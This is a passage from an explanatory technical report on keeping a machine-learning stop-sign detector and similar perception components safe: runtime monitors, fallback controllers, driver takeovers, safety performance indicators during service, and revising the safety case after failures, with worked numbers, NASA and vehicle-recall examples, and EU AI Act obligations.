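The 3/n rule gives an idea of how much testing this takes. To support a claim that the monitor misses at most 5% of out-of-scope inputs, testers need about 60 independent examples without a miss. To support a limit of one false alarm in 10.8 million frames, they need about 32 million independent normal frames without an alarm. The 60 examples also have to be representative of the out-of-scope inputs the car will meet, but testers can't take a random sample of conditions nobody has foreseen. Li and colleagues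 found that the features that best revealed one kind of foreign image often made detection of another kind worse, so a high detection rate on fog and blur is weak evidence that the monitor will detect snow on the lens.

Simple monitors avoid much of this difficulty. Engineers can inspect and test a rule such as "below 440 lux for two seconds" with ordinary methods, and the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that conventional software around a learned model can provide much of the assurance. The rule still depends on its sensor. A dirty light meter reads too low and causes false alarms, which drivers will notice. A meter stuck at a high reading would let the car continue after dark, so the car also needs a way to test the meter, perhaps by comparing its reading with the camera's exposure setting.

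## What should the system do when the model is wrong?

The detector will still make mistakes after passing every test, and the rest of the car has to keep them from causing harm. The car therefore needs a way to detect each likely error while it is driving, and a response that works in the time available.

### From a predicted error to a response

Hawkins and colleagues do not prescribe a format for the erroneous behaviour log, but a useful entry would trace an error to the harm it could cause. Suppose verification shows that the detector often loses a sign when a lorry passes in front of it. Engineers trace how the sign drops out of the object database, the decision component stops braking, and the car enters the junction at speed. They then look for a way to detect the error in time and choose a response that does not create a worse hazard.

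The log for the stop-sign car might include these entries:

| Error | Type | Possible harm | How the car could notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera keeps sending the same image | Input | The car misses every new sign | Time stamps stop changing | Slow down and stop |
| Low sun washes out the image | Input | The car misses a sign | Most pixels are at full brightness | Slow down |
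| A lorry hides a sign that the car has already detected | Output | The car stops braking | Signs do not vanish | Keep the sign in the database |
| The detector never finds the sign | Output | The car enters the junction at speed | A map shows a sign there | Brake for the mapped sign |
| A billboard looks like a stop sign | Output | The car brakes hard and another hits it from behind | The map shows no sign there | Slow gently and check more frames |
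| The model's internal values are unlike those in testing | Internal state | Unknown | A monitor of internal values | Ignore the frame |

The system should respond mildly when the model's internal state is unusual, because the model's answer may still be right. In Dario and colleagues' runway tests, the monitor of internal values rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. A car that ignores one frame loses a thirtieth of a second, but if it has to ignore many in a row, it can't see where it is going and should slow down or stop.

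The same reasoning applies to any unreliable alarm. When problems are rare, even a good monitor can give about 53 false alarms for every correct one. Stopping at every alarm then reduces total harm only if a needless stop does less than 1/53 of the harm that a justified stop prevents. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list both overzealous and insensitive monitors among the reasons a safety argument can fail.

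Hawkins and colleagues accept that the model may need less assurance if a component without machine learning backs it up. If the backup is a person, they want engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

### Noticing a wrong output

The simplest checks compare an output with what is physically possible. For example, ordinary software can reject a detected stop sign that appears to be moving along the road or to measure three metres across. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to keep machine learning out of such checks, so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. But limits for complicated behaviour are hard to set, because a speed that is acceptable in dry weather may be too fast in rain.

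Physical checks cannot reveal a sign that the detector has missed, so the car needs another source of information. In one scheme that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the car keeps a model of its surroundings, predicts each sensor's next reading, and compares it with the actual one. If only the front cameras' readings differ from the predictions, the sun may be dazzling them. If the readings from many different sensors differ, the world has probably changed, perhaps because a pedestrian has stepped out. For stop signs, a map is probably more useful than another sensor such as radar, which could show that something stands beside the road but not what is written on it. A map will lack new and temporary signs, so it can only back up the detector.

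The car can also estimate how likely an output is to be wrong. One method alters the parts of an image that most affect the model's output and counts how often the output stays the same. If 70 of 100 altered images still give "stop sign", the score is 0.7. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar object could produce the same wrong output every time, so a high score does not mean the input is familiar.

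An uncertainty wrapper estimates the chance of error from outside the model. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built one for traffic-sign recognition. A decision tree sorts images into groups by conditions such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. The researchers counted the model's errors in each group on separate data and calculated an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence. This limit is more trustworthy than a model's confidence in its own answer. However, a car would have to measure the rain and dirt itself, and the wrapper cannot identify which images in a group the model gets wrong.

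Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how much credit a safety case can give to such checks. In their example, the component may miss a stop sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of images. They combine the evidence like this:

p_unsafe ≤ p_miss(1 − p_out − p_caught) + p_out

Here p_miss is the upper limit on the miss rate from testing, p_caught is the share of misses that the component flags as doubtful, and p_out is the share of use outside the intended conditions, where the formula assumes that the detector always fails. If p_out is 0.05% and the component flags nothing, testing has to show a miss rate of at most 0.15%. If the component flags 85 of 200 misses (42.5%) in a test, the engineers can claim a p_caught of only about 30% at the 99.99% confidence they require, because the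 sample is so small. The permitted miss rate then rises to 0.21%.

The numbers are only illustrative. The formula counts every flagged miss as harmless, but if the car's response worked only half the time, the effective p_caught would be 15% and the permitted miss rate 0.18%. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that flagged almost every image would score very well. Engineers therefore need a separate limit on false alarms.

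### Voting over several frames

If the car has time to wait, it can take a majority vote over several frames. In Hawkins and colleagues' pedestrian example, the detector has a required accuracy of 80%. If the errors in five frames are independent, the chance that at least three frames are right is:

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.942

The vote is therefore right 94.2% of the time. But some errors come from the scene itself, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark wall. Suppose the detector is wrong in every frame of 10% of scenes. If its average accuracy is still 80%, it must be right in 88.9% of frames in the other scenes. A five-frame vote is then right in 98.8% of those scenes, but in only 89.0% of all scenes.

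| Frames | Accuracy if all errors are independent | Accuracy if 10% of scenes always fail | Distance covered at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.5 m |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 2.3 m |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 4.2 m |
| 15 | 99.6% | Just under 90% | 6.9 m |

If a tenth of scenes always fail, accuracy cannot exceed 90% however long the car waits. Going from 5 frames to 15 would add 4.6 metres of travel and raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

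Real errors persist from frame to frame. Groß and colleagues tested a classifier on series of ten images from cars approaching German traffic signs. It misclassified 7.89% of single images. Voting over the frames so far cut this to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame, partly because the sign looks bigger as the car gets closer. If the errors had been independent and occurred at the average rate, a vote over ten frames would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers added artificial bad weather to the images and kept most of it constant within each series, which helped errors persist, though real rain also lasts much longer than ten frames.

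Persistent errors also make estimates of uncertainty less reliable. If each of three frames has a 10% chance of being wrong, multiplying the chances gives 0.1%, and Groß and colleagues found this method highly overconfident. Using the highest uncertainty in the series was safer but far too cautious. Their best estimates came from a wrapper that also used the history of the series, such as the share of frames that agreed with the vote. In about two-thirds of cases, the wrapper could put the chance of error at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence.

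Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for nothing, so a majority vote isn't always the best rule. If errors are independent and the car brakes when any two of five frames show a pedestrian, it misses 0.7% of pedestrians, compared with 5.8% under a majority vote. But if each frame has a 1% chance of a false detection, false alarms are about 100 times as common.

### Redundant sensors and models

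A system can combine votes from several sensors without waiting for more frames. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them will detect 99.1%. To rely on this figure, engineers need evidence that the sensors fail independently, or at least a limit on how often they fail together. Rain may affect every sensor, but probably in different ways, so the car can detect the disagreement. An object that appears in none of the training data may cause the same error in every sensor, which would make their agreement misleading.

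Two copies of the same detector do not protect against this, because they make the same mistakes. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls. The main concern there is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. For the stop-sign car, that could mean a second detector with its own camera, a different type of model and different training data.

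A car with only one type of sensor has less to fall back on. Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the front radar from two models and relying on cameras. By July 2026, the US road safety regulator was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, that happened in poor visibility with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in use. Sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the US site Electrek. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and was still open. The investigation shows how one condition can disable all of a car's sensors of the same kind, though the crashes do not prove that radar would have helped.

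### A simpler controller that takes over

The Simplex architecture pairs a complicated controller, which performs well, with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor leaves the complicated controller in charge only while the simple one could still take over safely. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that only the simple controller and the monitor have to guarantee safety. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

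*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the idea on a pendulum that a neural network kept balanced upright by controlling a motor. The monitor calculated xᵀPx, where x is the pendulum's state, made up of two angles and how fast each is changing. The researchers chose the matrix P so that the simple controller could recover whenever xᵀPx was below 1. When it reached 1, the simple controller took over, and the network regained control only once the value fell below 0.1. The gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching between the controllers. When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the simple controller took over and brought it back.

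A single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check, so the monitor should test the predicted next state rather than the current one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time and because their limit was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also had the monitor check for late answers from the network, a sensible precaution because the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds and the controller needed an answer every 4 milliseconds.

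For the stop-sign car, the equivalent limit is the last point where it can brake in time. At 50 km/h, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 24 metres. If the brakes need half a second to respond and the monitor checks ten times a second, the backup has to take over about 32 metres before the line.

This only works if the monitor can detect when it needs to act. The pendulum had sensors that measured its angles directly, but the car relies on the detector to find the sign, so if the detector misses it, the monitor won't act. Simplex protects well against bad control decisions, but it needs separate information, such as a map, to protect against perception errors. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a demonstration for a taxiing aircraft in which several different monitors kept the system safe despite defects in the neural network.

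### Slowing down

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest four kinds of recovery action: a brief correction to the vehicle's course, degraded operation, a temporary halt, and abandoning the task. Degraded operation often means driving more slowly. Suppose fog halves the distance at which the detector reliably finds signs, from 80 metres to 40. With braking at 4 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the highest speed v from which the car can stop in time satisfies:

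v²/8 + v/2 = 40

The car can stop within 40 metres at speeds up to 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h. At 90 km/h, it would need 91 metres. By slowing to 58 km/h, the car can keep using the detector if engineers have evidence that it works at 40 metres in that much fog.

### Handing control to a person

In the AMLAS example of a car that may use its pedestrian detector only in daylight, the driver has to take over when the light fades. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers manage such takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A minority of drivers take much longer than the average.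 Reports from four manufacturers on takeovers in real cars gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, perhaps because those drivers were already expecting trouble.

A driver who has touched the brake may not yet understand the situation, so the car has to give drivers more than the takeover time. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended allowance was 5 to 15 seconds, on average about 6 seconds longer than drivers took to respond. Experiments often use 7 seconds, which may be too short for most drivers in real traffic. But if the takeover request comes very early, drivers may think it is a false alarm.

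At dusk, a handover can work if the car requests it early enough. If the light meter can read 10% high, an alarm at a reading of 440 lux may come too late, because the true level could already be at the limit of 400. Suppose the light can fall by 2 lux a second, and the car needs 2 seconds to confirm the reading and 10 for the takeover. The light can fall by 24 lux in that time, so the process has to start at a true level of 424 lux, and the alarm threshold should be a reading of 466.

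It goes dark within a second or two when a car enters a tunnel, so no threshold gives the driver enough time. At 90 km/h, the car would travel 300 metres in the 12 seconds the driver needs. The car needs either a map that shows tunnels ahead or evidence that it can continue safely at low speed with its headlights on.

A fallback helps only if the system can detect the problem and respond before harm occurs. For a stop sign, the car has to detect the error far enough from the line to stop. The table assumes a speed of 50 km/h, 0.3 seconds to detect the error, and braking at 4 metres per second squared.

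| Who brakes | Response time | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 0.2 s (assumed) | 31 m |
| A driver with the average takeover time | 2.72 s | 66 m |
| An older driver who was reading, on average | 4.33 s | 88 m |
| An older driver who was reading, two standard deviations slower | 8.0 s | 139 m |

If the car detects the error at 80 metres, the average driver can stop in time, but the average older driver who was reading cannot. The older drivers' takeover times come from situations without urgent danger, and people tend to react faster when the danger is obvious. Even so, a handover is a poor response to a missed stop sign. It suits conditions that change slowly, such as fading light.

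Cars can try to judge whether the driver is ready to take over. Liang and colleagues consider steering and pedal sensors well-tested predictors of takeover time, but regard measures of mental state, such as heart rate, as still emerging. The warning also has to get the driver's attention. 快科技 reports that the US regulator is examining Tesla's 2024 decision to change its degraded-performance warning from red to yellow and remove the sound. If the driver is asleep, any warning may fail, so the car needs another response for when nobody takes over.

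Engineers can measure the automatic responses by deliberately causing each logged error, for example by blanking the camera for a second, and timing what the car does. The results would be evidence for claim G6.9, that the system responds acceptably. To test handovers, they need a range of ordinary drivers behaving as they normally would while a car drives itself, because alert test staff would take over unrealistically quickly.

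### When there is no safe state

The usual last resort is to stop, but a stationary car is not always safe. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two fatal US crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether the system had stopped the cars. If the stop-sign car's camera fails in a quiet street, stopping may be a good response. On a motorway, the car first has to reach the hard shoulder, so it must be able to steer out of traffic without that camera.

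Some systems cannot stop. The balanced pendulum falls over if the motor stops, and an aeroplane cannot pause in mid-air. The backup in such systems has to keep doing the essential part of the job, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

If engineers cannot build such a backup, they must make sure the system rarely needs one. They can set stricter requirements for the model, since nothing else will catch its errors, or restrict where the system operates. For instance, a car that cannot leave a motorway lane without its main camera should not drive itself on motorways.

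## How is safety measured over months of service?

To measure safety over months of service, the manufacturer has to collect records from many journeys and compare them with the claims in the car's safety case. This shows whether errors are becoming more common, and whether the car still behaves as claimed after a foggy winter and two software updates. A fallback cannot show either, because it deals with a single error in the second or two before it causes harm.

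### Checking the component and checking its requirements

For the stop-sign detector, the online monitoring that Paterson and colleagues describe means checking that the detector still finds the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres (SR1).

Offline monitoring means watching for changes, on the roads or in the organisations that use the system, that would make SR1 the wrong requirement. SR1's distance of 80 metres depends on an assumed top speed. If a road authority raises a speed limit from 90 to 108 km/h, the car needs 113 metres to stop instead of 78 at the same rate of braking. The car could then enter the junction even though the detector met SR1. Measuring the detector would not reveal this problem, so somebody has to follow changes in road rules, read accident reports and compare both with the assumptions log.

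### When the right answer arrives late or never

To check the 95% figure, the manufacturer needs to know which frames contained a sign, but the car has only the detector's answer. In medicine, the correct answer often becomes known, but late. If a model misses a cancer on a mammogram, the hospital may not find out until the patient's next screening, perhaps years later, when the manufacturer may already have replaced the model.

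One remedy is a sampling audit, in which people label a small share of the recorded inputs. Suppose one frame in 200 shows a stop sign. Reviewers who picked frames at random would have to look at about 400,000 to see 2,000 with a sign. They could work much faster by using a map to find 2,000 approaches to stop signs and checking one frame from each. If the detector missed the sign in 100 of those frames, its miss rate is about 5%, give or take one percentage point. But this sample would exclude signs missing from the map, and the car has no backup for those signs. The audit therefore also needs some frames from places where the map shows no stop sign.

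Reviewing only suspicious cases takes less work but gives a misleading count of errors. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a medical arrangement in which clinical administrators examine cases after a monitor detects disagreement or falling performance, and their findings go back into the monitoring. Suppose such a monitor flags 200 of 10,000 cases, and the reviewers find 60 errors among them. If they also check a random 490 of the 9,800 unflagged cases and find 5 errors, they can estimate that the unflagged cases contain about 100 errors. On that estimate, the flagged cases contain fewer than half of all the errors. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only 5 errors, and the true number among the unflagged cases could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 230.

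Near-miss reports are another kind of evidence. A driver might take over just before a stop line, or the car might brake unusually hard after a late detection. These events are much more common than crashes, so a change in their frequency shows up sooner. However, the reports are incomplete, because a car's failure to stop at an empty junction may go unreported. An increase could also mean drivers have become better at reporting.

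The manufacturer can also estimate performance without new labels. Suppose tests showed a miss rate of 2% in clear air and 20% in fog. If fog increases from 1% of driving to 10%, the expected overall miss rate rises from 2.2% to 3.8%. This works only if the two rates still hold and the car can recognise fog. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that membership of a category such as "rain" or "night" may be uncertain. If the car is 70% sure that it is in fog, the estimate for that moment is 14.6%, a weighted average of the two rates.

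SafeML compares the distributions of recent and reference data, much as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does, and uses the distance between them to estimate how far performance has dropped. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications that include automated driving and the inspection of wind-turbine blades by drone. SafeML also brings in a person for cases such as concept shift, which comparing inputs cannot reveal. Such estimates are most useful for deciding when to commission an audit.

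### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) lets engineers check a claim in the safety case against service data. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, give it three parts: a metric, a threshold, and the exposure over which to measure it, such as a number of hours or journeys. For example, "at most 18 missed signs in 10,000 approaches" is an SPI, but "few missed signs" lacks a threshold and an exposure.

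UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, ties each SPI to a claim. If the metric breaches its threshold, the claim no longer holds. As Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain, the standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count bad outcomes such as accidents, from leading ones, which can give a warning beforehand. The stop-sign car might have these (the thresholds are only illustrative):

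| Metric | Kind | Threshold and exposure | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop lines overrun | Lagging | At most 1 in a million approaches | The car stops at junctions |
| Mapped signs that the detector never finds | Leading | At most 18 in 10,000 approaches | The detector finds signs in time |
| Frames that take over 75 milliseconds | Leading | At most 10 in a million frames | Detections arrive in time |

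The number of approaches matters as much as the limit on misses. Suppose the detector normally misses one mapped sign in 1,000. With a limit of 3 misses in 1,000 approaches, the indicator gives a false alarm only 2% of the time, but it detects a tripling of the miss rate only 35% of the time. With a limit of 18 in 10,000, false alarms fall below 1%, and the indicator detects a tripling almost 99% of the time. A car that meets 30 stop signs a day would need 11 months to make 10,000 approaches, whereas 1,000 such cars would need about eight hours. However, averaging across the fleet can hide a problem in one car, such as a scratched lens.

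An indicator can also look good because its data have stopped arriving. If the cars fail to upload their records, the recorded number of missed signs drops to zero. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe a proposal by Ratiu and others for "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators. In an AMLAS safety case, a set of indicators linked to the assumptions log could supply some of the missing support for claim G6.4, that a through-life process will manage violated assumptions.

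### An aircraft that steers itself along a runway

Denney and Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, show how to update an estimate of risk using indicators. Their example is an aircraft that taxis without a pilot's help. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes such an aircraft. A camera on the wing films the runway, a neural network of about 100 layers estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller then steers. Asaadi and colleagues tested the system in a flight simulator.

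The accident to prevent is a lateral overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. Denney and Pai consider one scenario, in which the aircraft taxis at 25 knots at dusk, in poor visibility, on a wet runway. It might stray from the centreline because the controller malfunctions or something obscures the runway markings. Several safeguards can keep these causes from leading to an overrun, including perception failover, which disengages the neural network, and emergency braking, which is used once the aircraft has strayed too far.

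The calculation starts with 32 flight tests before release, in which perception failover worked 24 times and failed 8 times. Denney and Pai represent this result as Beta(24, 8), a probability distribution over the failover's unknown success rate, with a mean of 24/32, or 0.75.

The indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. This limit comes from adding one standard deviation (0.075) to the mean, which gives 0.825, and treating 8 successes in 10 as good enough. Strictly, 8 in 10 is slightly below 0.825, so the limit should have been one failure.

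Next, suppose that operators want aircraft to spend less time on the runway, so they let the network stay engaged until the aircraft has strayed further than the original design allowed. Over the next 10 operations, the safeguard fails 4 times, breaching the indicator. To update the distribution, engineers add the new successes and failures to the old ones:

Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with mean 30/42 = 0.714

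The four failures also imply that something obscured the markings at least four times. Denney and Pai therefore update the estimated frequency of obscured markings from 10 in 200 (5%) to 14 in 210 (6.7%). When they put both new values into their risk model, the estimated chance of an overrun rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, a risk ratio of 1.49.

Finally, suppose that operators also allow larger deviations from the centreline, so emergency braking starts later and its estimated success rate becomes 0.96.

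| Stage | Failover success rate | Obscured markings | Overruns per 100,000 operations | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.75 | 5% | 1.60 | 1 |
| Network disengages later | 0.714 | 6.7% | 2.39 | 1.49 |
| Emergency braking also starts later | 0.714 | 6.7% | About 24 | About 15 |

### Safeguards that loosen without an accident

Denney and Pai use the term practical drift for what happens when people loosen safeguards one at a time for ordinary reasons, such as getting aircraft off the runway sooner. Each change seems justified because nothing bad happens, and the system gradually becomes more dangerous than its safety case describes. They compare this to keeping up with traffic that is moving above the speed limit, which often ends well but carries more risk.

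The absence of accidents is weak evidence that a change was safe. Even at 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, an airport has a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without one. It could operate at 15 times its original risk for months without an overrun.

The first change in the example left the official risk category at "low" because each category covers a wide range of probabilities, but the risk ratio increased. Denney and Pai suggest plotting this ratio over time, so that a rising trend gives warning of drift.

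They also insist that operators keep the original definition of a failure. If the network now disengages at a larger deviation, engineers must still count every case that would have broken the old rule. Redefining failure to match the new practice would remove those cases from the records but leave the risk. Similarly, if the stop-sign car's manufacturer reduced false braking by making the decision component wait for more frames, the original limit on stopping distance should still determine what counts as a failure.

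Practical drift comes from changes within the system. The model treats changes outside the system, such as runway markings wearing away, separately, using an estimate of how often each cause occurs.

### How far to trust the example

The numbers illustrate a method and do not measure the risk of a real aircraft. Denney and Pai assume that their starting estimate of 1.60 overruns in 100,000 taxi operations meets their target of one in a million, but it is 16 times as high.

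They also give a looser target for this scenario. If a tenth of all operations take place in these conditions, they allow one overrun in 100,000 such operations. The starting estimate exceeds that target too, by 60%. Even the looser target is too generous. A million operations would include 100,000 in these conditions, and the one overrun allowed among them would use up the allowance for the whole million, so the other 900,000 would have to produce none. A risk ratio of 1.49 thus measures the change from a starting point that was already too risky. Engineers should always report the ratio together with the absolute risk.

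Ten operations are also too few to show that the safeguard got worse. If its true success rate had stayed at 0.75, it would fail at least 4 times in about 22% of batches of ten. The limit of 2 failures would give a false alarm in 47% of such batches.

Most of the estimated increase in risk comes from obscured markings, which become 1.33 times as common. The relaxed safeguard's chance of failure rises from 25% to 28.6%, a factor of 1.14. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.52, close to the reported 1.49.

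The two updates also seem to count the same ten operations differently. In the first, all ten operations test the safeguard, and it succeeds in six. In the second, only four have obscured markings, the condition that triggers the safeguard in this example. If the safeguard was needed only four times, it failed every time, and the product of the two factors is about 1.8. If it was needed all ten times, markings were obscured more often than Denney and Pai assume, and the product is about 2.2.

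Denney and Pai acknowledge that their software passes only the mean of each distribution through the risk model, which leaves out a lot of uncertainty. Beta(24, 8) puts the success rate between roughly 0.58 and 0.88 with 95% probability, and Beta(30, 12) puts it between 0.57 and 0.84. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the fall in the mean from 0.75 to 0.714 could easily be chance. Denney and Pai plan to carry the full distributions through the model in future work.

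The calculation also assumes that the flight tests represent normal operations and that the trials are independent. Ten trips on the same wet runway in one evening would probably not be independent.

A real operator could still link each safeguard to a count and each count to the risk of an accident, but would need far more data, a consistent way to count when each safeguard was needed, and a starting risk that meets the target.

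### Keeping the safety case up to date

In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, a safety case that engineers revise using data from service. Asaadi and colleagues argue that the written argument should change between missions, at well-defined points, because its purpose is to convince people. A calculated level of confidence, however, can change during a mission, and the system can use it to decide when to slow down or stop. Paterson and colleagues cite Denney and Pai's work as an example of online monitoring, but the risk update in that work also takes place between missions.

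Adding up successes and failures has a drawback in long service, because old successes can drown out recent failures. If the safeguard had worked in 2,400 of 3,200 tests instead of 24 of 32, four failures in the next ten operations would lower its mean only from 0.75 to 0.7495. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues propose a rule that reacts faster. It divides the evidence for a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For a batch of frames with *r* passes and *s* failures, the three shares are:

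belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Eight passes and two failures give a belief of 0.67, with 0.17 each for disbelief and uncertainty. The rule increases confidence in the claim slowly when a batch has no failures, but immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief when a batch has any. The result is no longer an ordinary estimate of probability, which Herd, Heinemann and colleagues accept in order to get a quick response.

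They tried the rule on a detector of traffic cones at simulated roadworks. In tests before use, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. During use, a frame failed if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Confidence dropped after failures and then recovered slowly, as intended. But the monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator knew where every cone was, and a car on a real road would not have that information. Their published procedure also counts a frame without any cones as a pass, so an empty road would increase confidence in the detector. For the stop-sign car, exposure should be measured in approaches to signs, not frames or miles.

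Collecting the data is easier when the system already reports to a control centre. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues connected a safety case to a fleet of NASA rovers that map their surroundings together. The engineers wrote requirements in a restricted form of English, and software turned these into monitors that run on each rover and send their results to the ground. For example, a critically poor position reading had to improve within a second.

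The rovers' safety case initially assumed that two safeguards would each catch 99% of large position errors. One of the measures was the number of position errors detected, but that alone cannot confirm the 99% because it leaves out the errors the safeguards missed. To find those, the engineers would need an independent record of where the rovers really were, just as the carmaker needs labels.

### What the law requires after release

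Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lives. This duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, but as of December 2026 it probably affects few providers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not postpone Article 72 but did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what standards they must meet.

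According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, from 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to support the high-risk rules had appeared, and it covers quality management.

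The amended law requires a written monitoring plan but gives providers considerable freedom over what it contains. The European Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

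Article 72 does not apply directly to the stop-sign car or the taxiing aircraft, because the Act leaves vehicles and aviation largely to their own safety laws. Medical device manufacturers already have separate monitoring duties. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require them to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these rules. A cancer that a model missed and nobody has yet found will not prompt a report, so the manufacturer of a mammogram reader still needs audits to find such errors.

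## When an assumption fails, which earlier work must be redone?

An alarm, an accident or a safety indicator that breaches its threshold can show that part of the safety case is no longer true. The manufacturer then has to decide which stages to repeat. Repeating all six after every problem would be slow and expensive, but if engineers repair only the fault they can see, other claims may still depend on the same false assumption.

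### From an alarm to a decision

The first job is to contain the risk, often before anyone has a remedy. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, did this twice in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. While it worked on a remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and all the affected cars had these changes by 20 April. According to NHTSA, Waymo also recalled cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it restricted freeway driving until it had new software.

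Engineers then look for the cause. If the stop-sign detector missed a sign, they can replay the recorded frames through the original model on the development computer. If the original model finds the sign, the conversion or the car's computer is the likely cause. If it misses the sign too, they can compare the frames with others from the same junction in better weather.

Next, they need to find every claim that relied on the failed assumption. They can start from its entry in the assumptions log and follow the links in the argument diagrams. A claim can fail even if the model is as accurate as before. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that is right 87% of the time and is acceptable because it meets a certain kind of object only once in 10 hours. At that rate, it makes an error about every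 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every 2 hours, the classifier will make an error about every 15 hours, five times as often.

The team can then choose where to restart. Hawkins and colleagues note that a bad verification result may send developers back to model learning, data management or the requirements, "depending upon the nature of the findings". They do not match kinds of failure to stages, but the purpose of each stage suggests where to begin:

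| What failed | Example for the stop-sign car | Earliest stage to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The team overlooked a hazard | The car stops correctly at a sign, but on a tram line | 1. Scoping |
| A performance target was wrong | A detector with an mAP of 0.90 still places signs more than 1.2 metres out | 2. Requirements |
| The data lacked a required condition | Very few images show damaged signs at night | 3. Data management |
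| The model was a poor choice | The network shrinks each image so much that distant signs disappear | 4. Model learning |
| The tests were unrepresentative | Testers used still images, and the detector loses signs in moving video | 5. Verification |
| The device changed | A supplier replaces the car's computer | 6. Deployment |

The team works forward from that stage, because each stage uses what the earlier ones produced. New training data lead to a new model, which needs new verification. Paterson and colleagues also want the whole deployment stage repeated for every update, so every row ends with deployment.

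Some failures require the team to return to an earlier stage than first appears necessary. If a higher speed limit makes the 80 metres in SR1 too short, the team has to return to scoping, where it set SR1, even though the problem looks like a wrong performance target. Unrepresentative tests may also require new verification images, which the team produces and checks in Stage 3.

### Fog beyond the tested limit

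Suppose the safety case assumes that fog never exceeds ε = 0.5, the level above which the detector failed its requirement in tests. The manufacturer then starts a service in a river valley, where the cars detect mapped stop signs too late on foggy mornings.

To set a temporary limit, engineers have to convert ε into metres. Koschmieder's law, a standard approximation for daytime fog, gives the share of fog colour in the image of an object at distance *d* when the visibility is *V*:

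ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

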